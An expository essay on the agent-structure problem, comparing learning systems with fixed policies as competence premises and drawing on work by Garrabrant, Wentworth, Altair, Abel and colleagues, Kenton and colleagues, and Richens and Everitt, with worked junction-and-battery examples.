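# Learning to perform well or performing well by a fixed policy: which competence supports inferences to agent structure

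## The agent-structure question and the premise it needs

Some systems reliably bring about particular outcomes and adjust what they do when circumstances change. People tend to explain such behaviour by inner parts: a model of the world, a way of choosing actions by their predicted results, and a representation of what the system values. A system with these parts has *agent structure*. The agent-structure problem, an open question in agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed systems), is whether the behaviour guarantees the parts. Any theorem showing that it does must start from a condition on behaviour, a *competence premise*, and nobody has yet settled what that condition should be.

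The research group Dovetail, in *Agent structure problem*, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture" and explains why either answer matters. If the conjecture mostly holds, we can bound how agentic an AI system is by observing it from outside. If it fails, some systems perform well across many environments without agent structure, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

### Garrabrant's question and Wentworth's version

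In August 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked on the online forum LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The question is the earliest entry in the forum's *Agent-Structure Problem* index. Garrabrant acknowledged that neither term has a settled meaning, and asked for definitions that would make the implication true, useful and faithful to the original thought. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the implication true but empty. Garrabrant suggested that an agent-like architecture might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will reach the goal. Garrabrant mostly doubted that suitable definitions exist, but also proposed a wider version in which the agent-like architecture may lie in a program's causal history.

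*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) stated the question more precisely. Its premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. Wentworth hopes to conclude that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, for example, the system grows. Search here means a subsystem that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range, returns a plan, and otherwise barely interacts with the rest of the system, rather than a procedure that tries every action in turn. The world model also has a narrow interface, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Because the conclusion concerns these internal boundaries, Wentworth does not count a proof that a system merely behaves *as if* it had a model as sufficient. This excludes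 the standard coherence theorems, on which a consistent chooser acts as though it maximised some utility, and the Good Regulator theorem, on which every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

### A junction with two doors

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with one door on the left and one on the right. One door leads to a room with a battery, the other to an empty room, and from either room the robot returns to the junction. The three places are the *states*, and left and right are the *actions*. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Such a set-up is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Its dynamics are a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance of arriving in s′ after taking action a in state s.

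The battery may lie behind the left door (domain A) or the right door (domain B). A *domain* is one of the environments a system may be in, and domains differ in how actions lead to results. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), states, actions and goals stay the same across domains, and P changes. The *history* at time t is the sequence of states and actions so far, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each input. A *memoryless* policy uses only the current observation and any stated goal, while a *history-dependent* policy may use the whole history.

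The robot visits the junction T times and earns one unit of reward each time it reaches the battery. The best policy for the true domain earns T. The *regret* of any other policy is T minus its expected reward.

| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 | T |
| Go left with probability p at each visit | (1 − p)T | pT |
| Go left once; stay with left if the battery was there, otherwise go right from then on | 0 | 1 |
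| Read a sign at the junction that names the domain, and obey it | 0 | 0 |

Without a sign, the junction looks the same at every visit, so every memoryless policy falls under the second row. Its two regrets add up to T, so it loses at least half the available reward in at least one domain, however long it runs. The policy in the third row loses at most one unit, but it has to store one fact in memory. The sign in the last row is a *domain label*, an input that identifies the current domain, and with it a memoryless policy can achieve zero regret.

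Nothing is hidden from the robot within either domain. Wentworth rejects such a setting as too simple for a solution, because a framework for the problem must be able to represent the everyday world, which is full of hidden state. Without the sign, the junction has one hidden variable, which is the domain the robot is in. Yamin and colleagues treat the general case as a partially observable MDP, in which the system observes only part of what determines the results of its actions.

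### Altair's template

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to write down the kind of statement a theorem would have to make. The starting point is a pair of machines, policy and environment, that feed each other. The environment has a state s. The policy has an internal state m, which serves as its memory. For simplicity a single bit passes in each direction at each step. Four functions describe the loop: obs(s) is the observation that the environment emits, Φπ(m, o) is the policy's new memory after observation o, act(m) is the action it then takes, and Φenv(s, a) is the environment's new state after action a. One full turn takes the environment from s to

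Φenv(s, act(Φπ(m, obs(s)))).

At the junction, s includes the robot's position and the battery's location, but obs(s) gives only the position. Altair deliberately keeps the policy outside the environment, although real agents are part of the world they act on.

The next element is a class of environments, ENV, which all have the same set of possible states so that results are comparable across them. The class must be varied. If it held only mazes without loops, and success meant reaching the end, the rule "stay against the left wall" would always succeed, but nobody would say that rule has agent structure.

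Every policy then runs in every environment, and perf(π, t) is policy π's score on all the resulting sequences of environment states up to time t. Altair leaves the scoring rule open but considers expected utility the natural choice. Expected utility requires a utility for each environment state and a probability for each environment, perhaps with more weight on environments that have short descriptions.

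Altair excludes policies that score below a threshold r or whose descriptions are longer than a bound n. If n is very small, no policy within the bound performs well, so n must be at least the length of one policy that is actually an agent. For a fixed t, r cannot rise without limit, because t binary actions allow only 2^t sequences and therefore finitely many scores. Altair therefore replaces r with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance, and writes POL(t, δ, n) for the set of policies that remain.

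The last ingredient is a function struct(π), which assigns each policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1. An ideal agent gets 1, and a lookup table perhaps gets 0. The hope is for a function ε such that

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n) for every policy π in POL(t, δ, n).

The claim is trivially true if ε is 1 everywhere. To be informative, it needs ε(t, δ, n) to go to 0 for every n as t goes to infinity and δ goes to 0. (Altair's formula has δ going to infinity, apparently a leftover from the threshold r, but δ is a shortfall and so has to shrink.) A program's size, running time and score would then give a lower bound on its agent structure. Altair concedes that the limit may not hold. Some family of policies might reach perfect performance with no agent structure, or the result might depend on the order in which the limits are taken, in which case a weaker theorem could hold δ fixed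 and let only t grow.

This is only a template for a conjecture. ENV, perf and struct have types but no definitions, so no one can prove or refute it yet. Altair lists other forms a finished theorem might take: that better-than-average policies have some positive amount of agent structure, that the only optimal policy is the agent-structured one, that agent structure is formally undecidable, or that well-performing policies end up containing a model of the environment they are in.

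Theorists have filled in small pieces of the template. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about a single step, in which the environment is in state X, a policy takes action A, and the environment moves to state Y. Success means lowering the environment's entropy, its uncertainty in bits. A "blind" policy picks A independently of X. If a policy lowers entropy by more than any blind policy could, each extra bit of reduction requires at least one bit of mutual information between A and X, which is the information the action carries about the state. The theorem therefore supports a modest inference from performance to information about the environment. Inferring that a system contains a planner would take a much stronger result, since even noise-cancelling headphones carry a great deal of information about incoming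 sound.

### Lookup tables

A *lookup table* stores a separate action for each listed input and exploits no pattern among the inputs. For any policy that performs well up to time t, we can build a table that lists its action for every history it could encounter by then. This table acts identically up to t, so it has the same perf(π, t). If tables have a structure score of 0, then meeting a performance threshold up to a finite time cannot guarantee a score above 0.

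Philosophers raised this difficulty long before agent foundations existed. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour while only one was intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system processes information. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, observed that a table of every possible conversation up to some maximum length is finite, so computability theory does not rule it out. Such a table would, however, be impractically large. According to Alex's Notes, a reader's notes on Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, a system with |P| possible percepts and a lifetime of T steps needs |P| + |P|² + … + |P|^T rows. The notes give 10^150 entries for chess, while the known universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms.

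Altair's first remedy uses that size by limiting description length to n. If n is fixed and t grows, a table soon becomes too long to qualify. Any shorter policy with the same behaviour must be shorter because it exploits some regularity in the task, and Altair hopes to find agent structure in that compression. Aaronson reports a similar argument from critics of John Searle's Chinese Room, who say we could explain how a compact, efficient program converses like a person only by supposing that it contains representations of concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it, and the inference from compactness to particular inner parts remains an intuition.

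Harwood (2025) proves a narrower claim in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. Suppose a program gives the right output on k test inputs, and all the inputs and outputs differ from one another. A lookup table would have to hold 2k entries, which take at least 2k × log₂(2k) bits in even the most economical code. For a thousand tests that is about 22,000 bits, so a shorter program that passes them all is not a table. It may still compute a different function that happens to agree on the tested inputs. One reader objected that there is no sharp line between lookup and calculation, since a program might reduce its input to a remainder and do the rest by lookup. Harwood accepted that hybrids exist, but replied that such a program has already captured something about the function, which a pure table never does.

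The length bound also depends on the environments. At the unmarked junction, a table for the third policy needs only 2T − 1 rows, because only two histories can occur at each visit after the first, one for each domain. Table length grows exponentially when the environment class is varied enough to produce a great many histories.

Altair's other remedy is to enlarge the environment class. A finite table has finitely many rows, so a larger class may include histories that match no row, whereas a policy with agent structure may carry over to environments outside the original class. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, a post from a Dovetail fellowship, develops this idea into a small theorem about environments that keep growing.

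Neither remedy excludes the wall-follower, which can be described in one line and solves loop-free mazes of any size. To exclude it, the class must include environments where following the wall fails, and the template has no rule for when the class is varied enough. None of this refutes the general idea either. Wentworth allows a proof to use any one framework that plausibly fits the real world, but requires a disproof to cover all of them, including those in which environments have the regularities of actual physics. A table too large to fit in the universe does not come close to meeting that requirement.

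### A learner in the conclusion, performance in the premise

Altair's working hypothesis about agent structure describes a learner, with a world model that "starts out ignorant" of which world it is in and updates as observations arrive. The premise does not require learning, since perf(π, t) depends only on the environment states that a policy brings about. A policy with the right action built in scores at least as well as one that has to discover it.

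The junction shows how much the two competences can differ. If the sign is up, the two domains are equally likely, and perf is total expected reward, then the learner, which ignores the sign and tries the left door first, falls half a unit short of the ideal on average. The memoryless rule, which obeys the sign, matches the ideal. Once δ drops below one half, the filter removes the learner and keeps the memoryless rule. Without the sign, the order reverses, because no memoryless policy does well in both domains. Whether good performance requires learning depends on the environment class and on what the policy receives as input, and Altair's template specifies neither.

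Altair's group argues for the learner in *Agent*, a page on its concept of agency. It reasons that a sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment may make them worse in another, so a system that reliably improves matters must use the information it has received to determine which environment it is in, and must therefore have some kind of model of that environment. This argument holds at the unmarked junction. It is weaker where one rule suits every environment in the class, as with the mazes, or where the system receives the information ready-made as a label. Even at the junction, the argument may establish very little, because the robot's entire record of its environment is one bit, and a fixed rule uses that bit to select a door without any planning.

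There are proved results for systems that receive a label and for systems that do not. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, derive a world model from competence at stated goals in one fixed environment. Yamin and colleagues, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, ask what a system's memory must hold when part of its situation is hidden.

Requiring the system to learn would bring the premise into line with the conclusion, but it would exclude some systems that have a world model and a planner. A chess program that searches ahead using built-in rules has both, yet it need not learn anything during play, so a theorem about learners would not apply to it. The requirement must also remain a condition on behaviour. Richens and colleagues warn of circular reasoning in a similar case, where requiring an agent to adapt to interventions on its world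 model comes close to assuming that it has one. Regret can be used to state the requirement in terms of behaviour, for example as a limit on how much reward a system may lose while it finds out which domain it is in. The alternative is to require only that some fixed policy has low regret, which would include many more systems, such as the sign-reader and the wall-follower.

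## What separates a learning system from a fixed policy

A robot that tries the left door once and then keeps to the door with the battery has learned something, but the rule it follows never changes. Every learning algorithm is a fixed rule in this way, because it specifies in advance what to do after any history, including histories that lead it to change its behavior. "Fixed policy" therefore needs a narrower meaning if it is to exclude learners.

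*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an *agent* as any function that takes a history and returns a probability for each action. This is written λ: H → Δ(A), where H is the set of histories and Δ(A) the set of probability distributions over actions. The paper draws no real distinction between an agent and a policy. Its definition covers Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), which keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and revises it after every step. Anyone who knows the history and the starting estimates can work out the current estimates, and from those the probability of each action, so the whole procedure, including the updates, is a single function of the history.

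The same holds for machines with finite memory. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, describe such a machine by a finite set of internal states, a starting state s₀, an update function u and a policy π. At each step the machine computes its new internal state s_t = u(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t) from its previous state, its last action and the new observation, and then π turns s_t into action probabilities. The internal state includes everything about the machine, including its weights and memory. While the machine learns, u and π stay fixed and only the state changes, so a weight update and a new entry in memory are both changes to the internal state.

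### Four kinds of system

Four kinds of system tend to run together in discussions of learning and fixed policies.

| System | What its action depends on | What changes in use | Example at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy, told nothing | The current observation | Nothing | Always go left |
| Policy told its domain or goal | The current observation and the label or goal | Nothing | Obey the sign |
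| History-dependent policy, told nothing | Everything observed so far | Memory or activations | Try left once, then keep to the door with the battery |
| System whose weights change in use | Everything observed so far, by way of the weights | Weights | Keep a value for each door and revise it after every visit |

Nobody can see from outside whether a network adapts by changing its weights or by using a memory while its weights stay fixed, though people who work with neural networks often reserve the word "learning" for the first. Recurrent networks with fixed weights can also learn in use. If two such networks, one of each kind, give the same action probabilities after every history, they are the same function λ, and no condition on behaviour can admit one and exclude the other. A competence premise can therefore require that a system adapt, but not that it do so by changing its weights.

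Behaviour does reveal the other differences. We can test whether a policy is memoryless by presenting the same observation after two different histories and comparing the actions. We can test whether it depends on a label by changing the domain but not the label. If the sign is false, the sign-reader misses the battery on every visit, while the robot that tries a door and remembers the result misses it at most once.

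A system can depend on its history without learning. A preset routine that goes left on the first visit and right on every later one depends on history, because it has to count visits, but nothing it observes changes what it does. The routine and the door-trying robot always act identically if the battery is behind the right door, and differ only if it is behind the left door, where the robot collects it every time and the routine collects it once. So no amount of observation in a single environment can establish that a system learns. A premise about learning has to cover at least two domains, and it has to specify that the system isn't told which one it is in.

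### Learning as a search through other policies

Abel and colleagues try to say what learning looks like within the function λ itself. We first choose a *basis* Λ_B, which is any non-empty set of agents. A *learning rule* σ picks one member of the basis after each history. The basis *generates* λ in an environment e if some learning rule satisfies

λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that λ and e can produce together.

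Here σ(h) is the base agent that the rule picks after h, and σ(h)(h) is that agent's distribution over actions given h. For a neural network, each setting of the weights is a base agent, and gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, is the learning rule. At the junction, the basis {always left, always right} generates the door-trying robot. The rule picks "always left" until the robot finds an empty room, and "always right" from then on.

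Abel and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that, for any agent λ in any environment, infinitely many bases (sets of agents) generate λ without containing it. They number the possible histories and construct two base agents. One copies λ on the even-numbered histories and does something different on the odd-numbered ones, and the other does the reverse. Neither is λ, but a rule that switches between them according to the history's number reproduces λ exactly. Dividing the histories into three or more groups gives further bases. We can therefore describe every agent as if it were searching through a set of other agents, and they take this implicit search to be the behavioural signature of learning.

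An agent *sometimes reaches* a basis if its search can end, meaning that after at least one possible history it acts like one particular base agent forever, whatever happens next. If there is no such history, it *never reaches* the basis. A *continual learning agent*, relative to Λ_B and in environment e, is an agent that Λ_B generates and that never reaches Λ_B. A problem is one of *continual reinforcement learning* if all of the best available agents are continual learning agents.

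By these definitions, the door-trying robot learns and then stops, because from the second visit on it is identical to one of the two base agents. But the theorem covers every agent, including ones that plainly learn nothing, such as a robot that always goes left. If the basis consists of two agents that alternate between the doors, one starting with left and the other with right, a learning rule can reproduce "always go left" only by switching between them at every visit, forever. Relative to that basis, the robot is a continual learning agent even though it ignores everything it observes.

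### Ten grid worlds that switch

The definition gives more sensible results with a natural basis, as in an experiment by Abel and colleagues. The environment consists of ten grid worlds, which are Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different walls and rewards. Each has its own unique best policy. At each step, the environment switches to another grid world with probability 0.001, so each lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent observes its position but not which grid world is active.

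Both agents in the experiment use Q-learning. After taking action a in situation o, receiving reward r and arriving in o′, a Q-learner adjusts its estimate by

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max_{a′} Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)],

where γ discounts later rewards and α, the step size, sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. One agent kept α at 0.1 throughout. The other reduced α gradually to zero, as the classic convergence proofs for a single unchanging process require. Both mostly took the action with the highest estimate, and acted at random with probability 0.15. The basis is the set of all policies of that form, one for each possible table of estimates.

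Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward per step. When the step size α is close to zero, new rewards hardly change the estimates, so after a switch the agent keeps using a policy made for other grid worlds. Abel and colleagues call the result unsurprising, and it is mainly useful as an illustration. No member of the basis can be optimal, because any policy that suits the present grid world will be wrong after the next switch, so every optimal agent that the basis generates must keep switching between members.

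That conclusion depends on what the agent observes. If the observation included the number of the active grid world, a single memoryless policy could store the right action for each position in each grid world, and the agent would have nothing left to search for. In the paper's second example, a stream of labelled objects whose distribution shifts over time, the agent can likewise settle on one classifier (a rule that assigns a label to each object) if that classifier is best throughout. The problem is continual only if the data shift enough that no single classifier remains best.

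The usual practice in reinforcement learning makes this difference easy to miss. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) point out that researchers normally train a system, extract an "artifact" such as a finished policy, and test that. They propose to judge how an agent behaves in response to its experience, without separating training from testing. One version of their measure is the average amount of additional reward a fixed policy would have earned over the following steps, starting from each situation the agent reached. This average should go to zero for every fixed policy in a chosen set. They argue that, with no assumptions about the environment, only an agent that keeps learning could meet this standard.

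The measure is odd as a competence premise because agents get into different situations, and it compares each one only with what was still possible from its own situation. A robot that has locked itself in an empty room meets the standard perfectly from then on, since no policy could do better there. Bowling and Elelimy partly acknowledge this when they concede that the measure does not rank agents.

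### Does the choice of basis make the definition empty?

Abel and colleagues prove a result that seems to count against their own definition. Any continual learning problem stops being continual when its optimal agents are added to the basis, provided that at least one available agent is neither optimal nor in the original basis. The enlarged basis still generates all the available agents, but the optimal agents now belong to it and so reach it at once. Nothing about the environment or the agents has changed. If redrawing a set can change whether the same agent counts as a "continual learner", the term might not seem to describe anything about the agent.

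They first conjecture that any definition involving learning or convergence will depend on some arbitrary reference object, so theirs is no worse than its rivals in this respect. They also argue that the choice is far from free in practice. Engineers choose a network size, which fixes the basis, and an update method, which fixes the learning rule, and limits on memory and computation constrain both choices.

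The practical reply works for engineers, who know what they have built, but it helps much less with the agent-structure problem, where the internal organisation is what we are trying to infer. If we have to know a system's architecture before we can say whether it learns, then "it learns" is not a purely behavioural premise. We could instead define the basis by inputs rather than parts, and let it contain every memoryless policy over the observations and any label or goal. The sign-reader then belongs to the basis and counts as fixed. The door-trying robot falls outside the basis, but so does the preset routine, so the premise would still need to require good performance in several domains. Even with an agreed basis, there is no general procedure for applying the definition, because Abel and colleagues prove that whether a given agent reaches a given basis is undecidable.

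In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, the group (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) later accepted the dependence on a reference object and extended it to agency as a whole. They consider a policy that maps each state to an action. This policy is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but fixed if adaptation means responding differently to the same input. They credit the idea to the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame to others.

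Some of the same researchers have also found a measure that needs no basis. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's *plasticity* as the amount of information that flows from its observations to its actions. For n steps in one environment, it is

I(O → A) = Σᵢ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to n.

Each term is the number of bits that the observations so far provide about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already provide. For a set of environments, plasticity is the highest value that any of them yields. An agent that always acts the same way, such as "always go left", has zero plasticity, and so does one whose actions depend only on how much time has passed, such as a preset routine. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) studies the version with one agent and one environment.

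Plasticity still does not separate learners from label-readers. Suppose a coin toss decides where the battery goes at the start of a run. The sign-reader's first action then depends on one bit of information, and its later actions repeat the first. The door-trying robot always goes left first, its second action depends on one bit, and its later actions repeat the second. Each therefore has a plasticity of exactly one bit. If the battery's place is certain from the start, both have zero plasticity, as every agent does in a fully deterministic environment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues mention variants that measure how much observations influence the agent's choice of policy or its internal state. The policy variant again requires a basis, and the internal-state variant requires examining the agent's internals.

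*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* offers another measure that does not require a basis. It is the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce an agent's behaviour from a given time on. This number never rises, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues say that behaviour has converged once the number stops falling. With the battery on the right, the door-trying robot needs two states before its first visit and one afterwards. The preset routine needs the same number at each stage, so the measure shows when behaviour has settled but not whether experience caused it to settle.

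### Would it act differently in a different world?

Comparing the robot with the routine raises the question of what a system would have done if the world had been different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this question to define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit, however, would change the price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

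Their test uses causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. In the simplest example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is the opposite otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Changing q to 0.1 swaps these probabilities, so the mouse should then choose left.

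The graph also contains a *mechanism* variable for each of D, X and U. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, that of U is the cheese probability q, and that of D is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one variable, holds all but one of the others fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the remaining variable if the latter changes. For the mouse, this produces arrows from p and q to the decision rule.

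Further checks identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to how slippery the floor is, which shows that position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Its response to q doesn't depend on any later variable in this way, because the graph has none after the cheese. If the experimenter instead makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse also stops responding to q, which confirms that it was responding because of what its choice could achieve. Based on this pattern, the procedure labels D a decision and U a utility.

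The mouse has to be able to find out about each change. Kenton and colleagues suggest placing it in the same set-up many times and measuring its decision rule only once its behaviour has stopped changing. The test therefore measures the policy a system ends up with after it has had time to learn.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent chooses optimally under every intervention, and another requires it to break ties consistently. The theorem is thus about identifying perfect optimisers among the variables. It does not show that good performance implies agency, and an imperfect learner may fail the test. Suppose both doors now lead to the left room, so the robot's choice makes no difference. If the battery is in that room, the door-trying robot finds it and keeps choosing left. If the battery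 is in the other room, the robot finds nothing and chooses right from then on. Its choice still depends on the battery's location even though it can no longer affect the outcome, so the procedure would not label the choice a decision. The robot fits the informal definition, since it changes doors when the doors lead elsewhere, but it fails the formal test. The sign-reader also fails if the sign still names the battery's room.

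The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph leaves out the true utility but contains its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility is relative to this choice of variables, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites their remark to support its thesis.

### Frozen policies and the processes that made them

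A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is cold. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The trained policy in general is not an agent, because it is frozen. They regard this as a discovery about simple agents, whose goal-directedness often comes largely from the process that created them.

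Freezing the weights stops adaptation only if the policy has no other way to use its history. A frozen policy with a memory can try a door, record the result and act on it, while a memoryless one cannot respond to a change that its observations do not reveal. Knowing that a trained system's weights are frozen is therefore not enough to tell whether it would adapt, which requires testing the system itself.

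According to Garrabrant's longer version of the agent-structure conjecture, if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. Garrabrant therefore does not regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to obtain a table that acts like an agent may be to search for it using something with agent-like architecture. The clause about attention covers the case of a program that prints every possible table. Some of those tables would perform very well, but finding one among the rest may again take an agent.

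One reader asked whether the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, is an agent or part of a larger agent that includes the evolution of its ancestors. Garrabrant wanted "agent-like architecture" to be general enough to include evolution, but allowed that there may be degrees, and that evolution alone may not produce much beyond behaviour like the wasp's.

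For Kenton and colleagues, a competent memoryless policy produced by a long training run is not an agent on its own, but the policy together with its training process is. An experimenter can check this by changing the environment, training again and comparing the results. Garrabrant's conjecture leaves open whether the policy contains agent-like architecture, since that architecture may be in the training process instead. Neither position supports the inference that the trained network contains a planner. That inference requires the original, narrower conjecture, in which the architecture has to be in the program.

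The wider conjecture is much easier to defend but less informative. If training by gradient descent counts as agent-like architecture, then no trained network could be a counterexample, not even one that had only learned to keep to the left-hand wall of a maze. Predicting what a system will do in new circumstances also requires knowing what is in the system now, because a training process that has ended can no longer correct the policy it produced.

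### Fixed policies in deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) apply the distinction to deployed systems in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They criticise the "train-then-fix" paradigm, in which systems such as the backgammon program TD-Gammon and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained extensively and then competed with fixed policies. Using Abel, Precup and colleagues' definition, they argue that many deployed systems face a continual learning problem. Their claim covers cases where the world is too complex for any reachable fixed policy to be optimal and a reward signal is still available after deployment. They exempt problems with a reachable optimum, such as checkers, for which a program already has a provably perfect strategy.

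One experiment illustrates the claim with a pendulum that rusts. The agent applies torque to swing a rod upright and hold it there, while friction at the joint grows over a single run of 250,000 steps. One agent updates its policy throughout. Copies of its policy, taken every 30,000 steps, run without further updates for comparison. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies do as well as the agent that keeps learning. On the rusting one, they get worse as the friction increases because they never learned to apply enough torque. The pattern recurs across 30 runs.

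Their commercial cases are larger but harder to classify. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that uses live results to update how it matches drivers with riders, and Lyft credits it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. The code-completion tool Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. A cycle of releasing a model, collecting feedback and training the next takes one and a half to two hours. Within a cycle, each released model can have a fixed policy. So whether Cursor Tab learns in use depends on whether we count one model or the whole cycle as the system, just as with the thermostat and its designers.

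Behdin and colleagues face the same difficulty when they consider the objection that companies already retrain their models regularly. They accept that retraining is a legitimate learning rule, and that it can amount to continual learning if the system itself decides when to do it. They object to retraining that waits for engineers to notice a decline in performance. This is a reasonable concern for anyone running such a system, but it is about who controls the updates. It may not be possible to tell from the history of actions and observations whether an engineer or a program started the retraining.

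They also consider systems that adapt through their context, the text or data given to the model, without changing their weights. They grant that this could in principle be a continual learning rule, but leave open whether a limited context is enough for exploring and for working out which actions earned a reward. The pendulum experiment cannot answer that question because its frozen copies are memoryless. They receive the rod's position and speed, but neither the friction nor any record of how the rod responded to earlier torques. The experiment shows that a frozen memoryless policy fails when the dynamics drift, but it does not compare the learner with a frozen policy that remembers its recent attempts or one that receives the current friction as an input.

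## Competence when the system is told its task and domain

A frozen policy that receives the current friction as an input needs only the right response to each value and has nothing to learn while it runs. Two theorems derive a world model from this kind of competence. In one, the system receives a description of how its environment has changed. In the other, the system receives a goal and the environment stays the same. Yamin and colleagues observe that both theorems treat an agent as a map from a known task or domain to a policy, and that an observer extracts the model by querying this map at different inputs. Because neither theorem requires the system to learn while it runs, together they give the strongest support for a premise about fixed policies.

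### Named changes to the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe the environment by a *causal Bayesian network*. This is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. We can use the network to calculate correlations and the results of interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside. The network also contains a decision D, which the agent makes after observing some of the other variables, and a utility U, which depends on the decision and the environment.

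A domain is the same environment after an intervention σ. Richens and Everitt use *local interventions*, which change one variable's value by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as fixing a temperature at 20 degrees or raising it by 5 degrees. They also allow mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a stated probability. They exclude interventions that make one variable depend on another, because using these would assume some knowledge of the causal graph that the theorem is supposed to recover. For example, making Y depend on X makes sense only if Y is not already a cause of X.

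The agent receives σ as an input along with its observations. The competence premise is that, for every mixture of local interventions σ,

expected utility of π given σ ≥ expected utility of the best policy for σ − δ.

Here δ is the largest regret the agent may incur in any domain. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the task. First, the decision must not affect any environment variable that influences utility. Classifying images satisfies this, but steering a robot through a maze does not. Second, no single policy can be optimal for every probability distribution over the environment. This excludes tasks like the loop-free mazes, where one rule works in every maze and so reveals nothing about any particular one.

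If δ is zero, for almost all such tasks the policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly influences utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions require exact coincidences. For example, one variable may affect the spread of another but not its average, in a task where only the average matters to the decision. If δ is small but positive, the policies determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ. The approximate graph contains only real causal links but may omit some weak ones.

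Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. Anyone with the causal model can calculate an optimal policy for each intervention, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. They therefore call the policy and the model "informationally equivalent".

### How a switch of doors reveals a probability

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose the robot visits the junction only once and earns one unit if it picks the door with the battery. Either a night crew or a day crew places the battery, and the night crew is on duty with probability 0.7. The night crew puts it in the left room with probability 0.8, and the day crew does so with probability 0.3. The robot observes neither the crew nor the battery. An experimenter knows the reward rule but none of these probabilities. The experimenter can describe an intervention to the robot and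 watch which door it picks.

An optimal robot goes left if the experimenter says that the night crew is on duty, and right if the experimenter says that the battery is certain to be on the right. Suppose the experimenter instead says that the night crew places the battery as usual with probability q, and that otherwise the battery goes on the right. Going left finds the battery with probability 0.8q, and going right finds it with probability 1 − 0.8q. The robot goes right when q is small and switches to left at q = 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625. The experimenter observes this switching point and uses it to calculate the probability that the night crew places the battery on the left, 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

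The same procedure with the day crew gives 0.3. Because the two numbers differ, the crew must be a cause of the battery's location, so the graph has an arrow from crew to location. The experimenter then stops setting the crew and finds that the battery is on the left with probability 0.65. If w is the probability of the night crew, then 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.65, so w = 0.7. The experimenter has recovered the whole network from the robot's choices between two doors.

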